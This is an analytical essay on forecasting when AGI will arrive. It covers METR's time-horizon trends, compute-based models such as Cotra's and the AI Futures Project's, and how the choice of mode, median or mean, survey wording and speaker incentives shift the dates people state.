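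The forecasters reply that the trend must eventually bend upward. An AI system that can do tasks of any length as well as a person has an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. They also think that a system able to handle one-year projects needs few new skills for two-year ones. This is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it doesn't tell us when, and METR's comparison of curves found no sign of one by early 2025.

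Growth could also speed up because AI systems help build their successors. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that using AI in its own research caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the doubling time had been two months from March 2026 onwards, the horizon would reach a work-year in May 2027. Soon after the report, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

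Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the faster pace may last only as long as spending keeps growing this quickly.

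The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He argues from the cost of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and code. When it was a small part of the cost of training a model, companies could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of the training, another tenfold increase makes the whole process several times more expensive, and Ord thinks the gains per dollar are poor. If the doubling time rose from four months to twelve in January 2027, the projected date for the work-year would move from July 2028 to the middle of 2031.

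The best reply to Ord is that companies may find cheaper ways to train, as they have before. The 2026 measurements show no slowdown on well-defined tasks, but they are too early to count against a prediction about 2027.

### Would a work-year be enough?

Nobody has shown that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon would be AGI. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs or mean that it could do everything a professional does in a day. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can grade. Task length is also easy to misread, since a thousand one-hour problems that a thousand people could solve separately don't count as a thousand-hour task.

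Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A 40- to 100-fold gap adds about two years to the forecast date if horizons double every four months, and three to four years if they double every seven months. AGI has to cover a wide range of work, so a date based on the software horizon alone is probably too early.

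*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's attempt to cover more of this work. It adds far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

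Some critics say AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, and that no trend can predict when someone will have them. LeCun, for example, thinks today's language models lack a basic understanding of the physical world, and he works on a different kind of system. If he is right, the horizon for software tasks could pass 2,000 hours without AGI being achieved.

The usual answer is that past growth already includes new ideas. Partway through METR's record, researchers learned to train models to reason at length, and the horizon kept growing. On this view, the trend reflects how often the field has useful ideas, so nobody needs to predict each one. This argument works if the missing idea resembles the earlier ones, which improved performance on tasks that a computer can check. It is less convincing for judgement, which is hardest to check automatically. The critics would have a weaker case if scores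 on METR's new tasks rose as quickly as scores for coding.

### Kurzweil, Legg and the computing power of a brain

Earlier forecasters had no task lengths to extrapolate, so they used computing power and took the human brain as the threshold. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He then extended the historical growth in computing power per dollar and concluded that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 2020. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which left roughly a decade to develop the software.

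Shane Legg's date has the same origin. He has said that he read Kurzweil's book around 2001 and accepted its claim that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make it increasingly valuable to find learning methods that could use both. By 2011 his probability distribution had 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, and he has kept close to 2028 since.

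For both dates, the trend in hardware can suggest when a computer will perform as many operations as a brain, but not how long people will then need to write the software. Kurzweil's estimate of a decade for that step was a guess. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's operations moves the date by only about five years.

In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. She assumed that the amount of computation a developer could buy would rise as chips got cheaper and budgets grew, while the amount needed would fall as algorithms improved. Transformative AI would become affordable in the year the two amounts met.

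The amount of computation needed was very uncertain. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the low end, she supposed that training a model might take about as much computation as a brain performs before adulthood, around 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, developers might have to repeat all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹ operations. The two figures are 56 doublings apart. She gave most weight to hypotheses between them, several of which involved training a network roughly the size of a brain on tasks of various lengths.

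Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think a system that could automate AI research might be transformative enough, even if it couldn't do every other kind of work. This part of the revision came from lowering the threshold, not from new measurements of the brain.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, still uses computing power but no longer compares it with a brain. It forecasts AGI in two stages. The first ends with the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second ends with AGI, which the group defines as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive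 tasks.

The model projects how fast *effective compute* grows, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. It also needs a threshold, the amount of effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The group first set this threshold from METR's time horizons, but later saw two large weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, and people disagree sharply about whether growth in the horizon speeds up. In the summer of 2026, the group added two other ways to set the threshold.

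One of these uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. In the simplest version of the model,

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

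which is spring 2028 for an estimate made in summer 2026.

The threshold is easier to interpret here than a time horizon, but the current value is hard to determine. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 put their uplift at 4 on average. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Automated Coder is 13 months away if the current uplift is 4, and 33 months away if it is 1.2.

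The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. The uplift reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. After correcting for an unusually strong new model, Kokotajlo got about three and a half months. He then lengthened this to five, partly because he respects Ryan Greenblatt and his own colleague Eli Lifland, who both think growth is slower.

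The full model replaces steady doubling with a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Uplift grows faster as this share nears 100%, because fewer tasks have to wait for a person. In the model, AI also speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster and the Automated Coder arrive sooner.

The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects a slowdown and estimates current growth at five to seven times a year. If the required revenue were 30 times today's (an invented figure), the company would reach it in about 18 months at tenfold annual growth and in 23 months at sixfold annual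 growth.

Each forecaster then weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and combines the results. To get from the Automated Coder to AGI, the model estimates how much AI improves researchers' choice of experiments. It also simulates the training of new AI models, because a better algorithm has no effect until somebody trains an AI model with it. Finally, the forecasters adjust the answer by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60 percent. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the forecasting model.

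All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but admit they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he settled his uplift figures. Sarma and colleagues are right to want hostile outside testing of influential models like this one, comparable to the scrutiny that climate models receive.

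The forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If governments slowed development, AGI could arrive later than the group's dates without proving the model wrong. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the group published a newer forecast with shorter timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent.

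### Chips, power and money around 2030

A doubling time stays steady only if the causes of growth continue, and much of recent progress has come from using more chips. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI examined whether this increase in chip use could continue to 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch concluded that this pace was probably feasible until the end of the decade and would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. It named electric power and the supply of chips as the tightest limits.

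Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in "The case for AGI by 2030" (2025) that growth in the resources used for AI can't last much longer, because by about 2030 AI would need too large a share of the world's chips, electricity and investment. Either AI becomes capable enough before then to pay for further growth or speed up its own research, or progress slows. Todd therefore sees the years up to about 2030 as unusually likely to bring AGI.

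An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the yearly hazard. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that AGI needs at most ten billion times today's effective compute, and thinks each of the ten tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to be the one that is enough. Each step then has a 7 percent chance. If better chips, bigger budgets and better software together increase effective compute tenfold each year from 2027 to 2030, the hazard starts at 7 percent and rises to almost 9 percent in 2030. If growth then slows to one doubling a year, the hazard falls to about 3 percent in 2031.

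This forecaster can be unsure that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still think it much more likely to arrive in a given year before 2030 than in a given year after. If 2030 ends without AGI, she should move her median later by more than a year or two, because the years she considered most likely have passed.

Recent spending fits the first half of the argument, since money has not run out yet. The AI Futures Project's figures show revenue still growing very fast, and Halstead says he now expects more capital spending on AI than he did in December 2025. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000.

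The same figures show why growth has to slow. After a year of growth at 62 percent a month, the median researcher would be using about $780,000 of AI a day. Even at tenfold growth a year, a company's revenue would rise from $30 billion to $30 trillion, about the size of the American economy, in three years.

Projected electricity use also suggests that growth in training compute will slow. In 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that electricity use by the world's data centres would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, or about 15 percent a year. Chips do more computation per unit of electricity each year, but this improvement is far too small for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year on 15 percent more electricity. Developers can make up the difference for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips and electricity for their biggest training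 runs. The projection may well be too low, but building data centres faster would delay the limit by a few years at most.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that progress slows when growth in computing power slows. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, automated researchers might keep software improving quickly after 2030, and the hazard might not fall. But those researchers would still need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would delay their experiments.

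## How a spread of probabilities becomes a single year

A forecaster can honestly reduce her probabilities to one date in several ways, and the resulting dates can be almost two decades apart.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a yearly hazard of 10 percent from 2027 to 2030, because she expects computing power to grow fastest in those years, and 4 percent in every later year. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is that year's hazard multiplied by the chance that it hasn't arrived already. For 2028, that is 10 percent of 90 percent, or 9 percent.

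| Year | Chance AGI is still to come on 1 January | Hazard | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 90.0% | 10% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 2029 | 81.0% | 10% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| 2030 | 72.9% | 10% | 7.3% | 34.4% |
| 2031 | 65.6% | 4% | 2.6% | 37.0% |
| 2036 | 53.5% | 4% | 2.1% | 48.6% |
| 2037 | 51.4% | 4% | 2.1% | 50.7% |
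| 2046 | 35.6% | 4% | 1.4% | 65.9% |

Her single most likely year, which statisticians call the *mode*, is 2027. Her median is 2037, the first year in which the last column passes 50 percent. The mean takes a little more work. The first four years contribute (1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.09) + (3 × 0.081) + (4 × 0.0729) ≈ 0.81 years to the average wait. In the other 65.6 percent of cases, AGI takes four years plus an average of 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 more. So

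mean wait = 0.81 + 0.656 × 29 ≈ 19.8 years,

which gives a mean of about 2046. She could tell one journalist 2027, another 2037 and a third 2046 without changing her mind about anything.

The most likely year is the strangest of the three. When the hazard is constant, it is always the next year, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. If 2027 ends without AGI and she keeps the same hazards, her most likely year becomes 2028, and a year later it becomes 2029. Someone who heard only those answers would think she kept pushing back her forecast.

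### Why the three years are so far apart

AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive a century from now, so a forecast distribution tends to be bunched together in the early years, with a long tail of later ones. The tail doesn't affect the mode. The median depends on how much probability is in the tail but not on how far the tail extends, while the mean depends on both.

If the made-up forecaster changes only her beliefs about the years after 2030, cutting the yearly hazard from 4 percent to 2 percent, her most likely year is still 2027 and her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is still 34 percent. But her median moves from 2037 to 2044, and her mean from 2046 to 2062.

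Real forecasts have the same shape. According to Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI at the time peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. His 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. One reason for such a long tail, according to the AI Futures Project, is that growth in computing power and human labour slows later on.

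Even the most likely date depends on how a forecaster divides up time. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Yet Ord calculates that the distribution gave transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in that term and a 35 percent chance in the next. The next term is more likely because it contains more years that are almost as likely as 2028.

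Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people quoting different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that ten to twenty years is more likely. The made-up forecaster could say something close to both. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Ord and Kokotajlo differ even when both report a median. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, eight years after Kokotajlo's for a similar event.

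Another problem with the mean is that it becomes infinite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. A hazard of 4 percent a year, continued forever, makes AGI certain eventually. Suppose the made-up forecaster instead gives "never" a 10 percent chance and reduces every yearly probability in the table by a tenth to make room for it. Her most likely year stays at 2027, her chance by the end of 2030 falls to 31 percent and her median moves to 2040. Her mean, however, is now infinite, because it includes a 10 percent chance of an infinite wait.

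She could average only the cases in which AGI arrives, which gives 2046 again but leaves out the chance that it never does. Or she could replace "never" with a made-up year, but then the mean depends mostly on the year she picks. It is 2061 if she picks 2200 and 2141 if she picks 3000. The median is safer because it is still an actual year as long as "never" has less than a 50 percent chance.

### Two deadlines in "by 2030"

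Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 may mean before the year begins or before it ends. The made-up forecaster gives a 27 percent chance that AGI arrives before 1 January 2030 and a 34 percent chance that it arrives by 31 December. If one newspaper reports the first number and another reports the second, readers may think she has become more confident or that the numbers came from two forecasters who disagree.

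A median year raises the same problem. Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at the end of 2029 in August 2025 and at December 2030 the following January. Both dates could be rounded to 2030, although they are about a year apart. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland placed old forecasts that named only a year in the middle of that year. This is reasonable for a graph, but it can be off by half a year in either direction. With a 10 percent hazard, half a year changes the probability by three or four percentage points.

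### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The best-known confusion between a most likely year and a median began with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft started in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, acknowledged the change in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

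Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. In a footnote on the scenario's front page, the team told readers that its medians were somewhat later and that the story depicted "something like our mode". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces the footnote.

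Many people read the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. When the authors published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several publications reported that the authors had postponed the date. *Inc* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The authors replied in January 2026 that they had never been confident of 2027, and that the coverage had compared the year they had previously considered most likely with new figures of a different kind.

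The new figure in *The Washington Post*, December 2030, was Kokotajlo's median. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, the move from 2027 looks like a delay of about three and a half years. His earlier median was 2028, however, so his median had moved by about two and a half years. He had become less confident of an early date, but about a year of the apparent delay came from comparing his new median with a different summary of his earlier forecast.

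*The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* made a larger mistake. They took dates from the model's website, which at first displayed results based on Lifland's estimates, and presented them as Kokotajlo's view. In 2025 Lifland had posted a run of the model with his own settings, which jessicata includes in the collection, and it reached an automated coder in May 2031. His median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, was already 2030 when the scenario came out, so the gap of about four years between 2027 and May 2031 overstates how far his forecast moved.

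The website's dates came from running the model with every input set to its median value. They weren't Lifland's medians, and a date produced this way can differ a good deal from the median of the model's results. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a plan built from medians takes two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, and the median for the whole project is 11 years.

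A story that gives each step its expected length has the same weakness. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compares *AI 2027* to a plan whose steps add up to four months for a project the planner expects to take six. The extra two months allow for delays that can't be assigned to any particular step.

Another commenter there asked why a team with medians of 2028 and 2031 hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, and called the choice of the most likely year a bit disingenuous. A co-author of the scenario answered that the most likely year is acceptable if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about the choice. This rule is useful because it excludes some misleading choices, such as a 2027 scenario from the made-up forecaster, who gives AGI only a 10 percent chance by the end of that year. *AI 2027* meets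 the percentile requirement if its supporting forecast of about 25 percent for superhuman coders is the right figure to use.

AI 2027 does less well on openness. Its authors disclosed the difference, but in a footnote and a blog post, while the year was in the title. They later conceded that the comparison was "tricky" for journalists, because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page could also mislead people by describing April 2027, when a company in the story has just built a superhuman coder, as the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The authors presumably meant the course of events up to that point, since the reasons that follow concern security and government intervention, but a visitor could easily think they meant the month.

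The authors have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and the website now displays results based on Kokotajlo's estimates. They also wrote to each publication. One replied and denied that anything in its article was wrong, according to a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Ord expects some people to treat the scenario as discredited when 2027 ends without AGI. Most people, he writes, treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope the public takes it as a median. Such complaints are a predictable result of putting a year in a title, but they would be unfair to Kokotajlo, who thought in April 2025 that AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of that year.

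### A request for a date has to name the summary

Statisticians have studied this problem in forecasts of profits, temperatures and prices. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone asking for a single number should either name the summary they want, such as the mean or the median, or tell the forecaster in advance how the answer will be scored. Otherwise, he notes, quoting Engelberg, Manski and Williams, some forecasters may report the mean of their distribution, and others the median, the mode or some other point.

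Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show what can go wrong. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the values and always reports the correct mean. Another, the pessimist, ignores all the evidence and forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, where lower is better. But the pessimist does slightly better when forecasts are scored by average absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

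The statistician loses because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the statistician reported the mean, which is more than twice the median for this asset. Gneiting adds a forecaster who has the same knowledge but reports the median, and that forecaster's average absolute error is lower, at 0.86. A reader who compares one person's mean year for AGI with another's median could likewise credit the wrong person with better judgement.

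Asking for the most likely value is awkward. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists it among the summaries for which no scoring formula reliably rewards an honest answer, although this applies to continuous quantities, not to a choice among separate calendar years. For AGI, the simplest remedy is to ask for the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, so she knows to answer 2037.

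### The least a forecast should state

A median alone still leaves out much of what people need. Suppose a second made-up forecaster gives AGI a constant 6.2 percent hazard each year from 2027. Her most likely year (2027) and median (2037) match the first forecaster's, but she gives AGI only a 23 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, compared with the first forecaster's 34 percent.

Some public statements give more than one point of a distribution. In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he described a similar level of AI as possible by those years and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The first phrase gives a most likely period, and the second gives something like an upper limit. But "almost certainly" could mean 90 percent or 99, and "no later than 2030" has the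 two readings described earlier.

One commenter on *Broad Timelines* suggests reporting the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, because American colleges report their students' test scores in much the same way. For the first made-up forecaster, these are 2029, 2037 and 2054. Another commenter thinks three numbers would confuse more than 90 percent of people. For those people, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That summary is fair for a conversation but can't be scored, because even a forecaster who gives AGI a 5 percent chance before 2030 can't rule it out.

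A usable forecast therefore needs at least an event, an exact deadline, and three probabilities or quantiles. These should fall early, near the middle and late, so that readers can see the tail. The first made-up forecaster could use the harder Metaculus question as her event and give it a 34 percent chance by 31 December 2030, 51 percent by 31 December 2037 and 71 percent by 31 December 2050. If she thinks AGI may never arrive, she should also give the probability of that.

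## How wording, choice of speakers and habit shift stated dates

Researchers can ask a forecaster for the year by which AGI reaches a given probability, such as 50 percent, or for the probability of AGI by a given year, such as 2037. If she has a single distribution in mind, her answers have to agree, so someone whose median is 2037 should give 50 percent for 2037. But people asked for a probability tend to put AGI much later than people asked for a year.

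The wording of a question, the speaker's job and a habit of placing AGI a comfortable distance away can each move a forecast date by years, even though none of them is evidence about AI.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of the two wordings at random. Half said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent after 17 years (about 2040) for people who named years, and after 34 years (about 2057) for people who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 pools all 1,714 answers.

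The pooled date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is less than the gap between the two wordings. Wording didn't cause this shift, because both surveys used both versions, and even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 37 years of 2022. But a reader who compares a survey that asked for years with one that asked for probabilities could find a shift this large even if nobody had changed their mind.

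The difference also changes the implied chance of HLMI by the end of 2030. Assuming a constant yearly hazard, a median wait of 17 years from October 2023 implies about 25 percent, and a median wait of 34 years implies about 14 percent.

AI Impacts, the research group behind these surveys, had already seen the pattern in its 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Its *Chance date bias* reports modest evidence of the pattern among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) adds a 2019 survey in which 289 researchers forecast when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a slightly easier milestone. Those who named years gave timelines 57 percent shorter than those who named probabilities, equivalent to 17 years instead of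 40.

Nobody has shown why this happens or which answer is more reliable. One possible cause is that some respondents think AGI may never arrive. A person who gives "never" a 20 percent chance has no true answer when a survey asks for the year in which AGI becomes 90 percent likely, so any year she gives is too early. If the survey asks for probabilities instead, she can answer 60 percent for fifty years from now. This would explain the late part of the curve better than the median. Respondents may also take the numbers in the question as hints, since a list that runs to 50 years suggests that 50 years is a reasonable wait.

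Grace and colleagues tried a third approach. They asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then projected that pace forward. A researcher who joined ten years ago and thinks the field has since covered a third of the distance would get a projection of 20 more years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the pooled answer for HLMI and far below the 93 years respondents gave for full automation of labour.

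Some surveys ask respondents to choose among set scenarios. One by the Forecasting Research Institute offered experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* ..., objects that experts could not reject all three. An expert who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described still had to pick one, so the share of experts who picked a scenario is a poor guide to the probability that it comes true.

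Laypeople can be far more sensitive to wording than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but they would also benefit from a quick check, which is to ask the same person for both a date and a probability. If she names 2037 as her median and then gives AGI a 35 percent chance by 2037, her answers conflict, and she should reconsider them before publishing either.

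### People who volunteer a date and people who are asked

Most of the dates in the news come from people who chose to announce them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned a collection of such public predictions, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses it to make seven comparisons between a survey and public statements by similar people. In three of them the survey's median was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and in one it was 2 years earlier. In the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts' ballpark estimate is that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements do.

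The 23-year difference comes from predictors who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, and the collection has only a handful of those. The other three differences average about five years. But the true gap may be larger than the recorded one, because if somebody said that AI would exist by 2060, AI Impacts recorded 2060, even though the speaker may have thought AI would more likely than not arrive decades earlier.

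People with a surprising opinion have more reason to publish it, and "AGI in five years" makes a better headline than "AGI in fifty". Selection also happens earlier, when people choose careers. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend her working life trying to build it. Among statements made since 2000, the median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. AI Impacts suspects that this kind of selection makes AI experts too optimistic, perhaps by decades. The same gap would appear if AGI researchers understood the problem better, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

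Shane Legg's history at least fits this order, since he accepted Kurzweil's argument years before he helped to found DeepMind.

Surveys reduce this problem, but their respondents have usually thought about the question for less time than public forecasters have. Grace and colleagues got responses from 15 percent of the researchers they contacted in 2023 and found no sign that the rest would have changed the results much. But only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Many of the others presumably came up with a number on the spot, which may be why the wording changed their answers so easily.

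Stated dates also depend on who responds. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Zhang and colleagues found timelines 49 percent shorter among those with Asian degrees in 2019, but the difference was no longer significant after they controlled for the question's wording and other features of the survey.

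In 2026, AI company leaders give much earlier dates than surveyed experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Altman, Musk and Amodei all named years before 2030. The choice of speakers can't explain all of the difference, because the two groups were also predicting different events.

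### What a company head gains from a short date

The head of an AI company has to attract investors and staff, which is easier if they believe AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. Large technology firms have been investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and observers take this as a sign that well-informed people expect transformative AI. But the firms that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, which help to justify the spending. A firm may also spend heavily while doubting that AGI is near, because it can't risk a rival getting there first.

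Predicting that AGI will arrive soon also has drawbacks for a company, since it invites regulation and damages the speaker's credibility if the prediction fails. But the prediction brings in money right away, while the damage to credibility comes later and only if people remember what was said. Until April 2026, OpenAI had a more direct incentive because its contract with Microsoft tied some payments to AGI.

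Defenders of these forecasts answer that company heads know things the public doesn't. They see models months before release and the results of experiments that their companies never publish. This is a reasonable point, and METR's visit to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives it some support. METR's researchers, who didn't run the company or set its forecasts, also concluded that its progress had sped up, and Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier after their report.

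Seeing the next model early helps a company head a lot in predicting the next year, but much less in predicting the three or four years after that. An outsider who hears only the date also can't tell how much of it comes from unpublished results and how much from the need to raise money.

How much to discount a short forecast depends on how likely the speaker would be to give one even if AGI weren't close. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving within three years. She thinks the head of an AI company would predict this with 90 percent probability if AGI were that close, and with 60 percent probability if it weren't. (These numbers are invented.) Hearing the prediction multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises her estimate to 39 percent. If the same person declined to give a short date, against the speaker's own interest, her estimate would change more.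 Her odds would be multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and her estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 10.

Financial incentives can't fully explain early dates. By 2011, Legg had settled on a date close to 2028, long before anyone spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Kokotajlo kept his short timelines after he left OpenAI.

### Many dates from a few sources

People without time to study AI progress have to rely on the judgement of others, and specialists also do this to some extent. Legg took the core of his argument from Kurzweil. Kokotajlo adjusted one of his doubling times partly out of respect for Greenblatt and Lifland. Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's measurements would move them all in the same direction.

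This makes a long list of similar dates less impressive than it looks. If the errors of any two forecasters have the correlation ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is worth only as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. Adding another hundred wouldn't help, because at that correlation no number of forecasters is worth more than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the original twenty are worth about seven.

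Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all read about the same new AI systems. Many of them also read each other. Sarma and colleagues also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which found it plausible, though not certain, that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. By their own description, this assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both it and their paper.

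If METR's trend is sound, forecasters are right to use it, but a reader should count it as one piece of evidence, however many of them cite it. It helps to ask forecasters where their numbers came from and to collect their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

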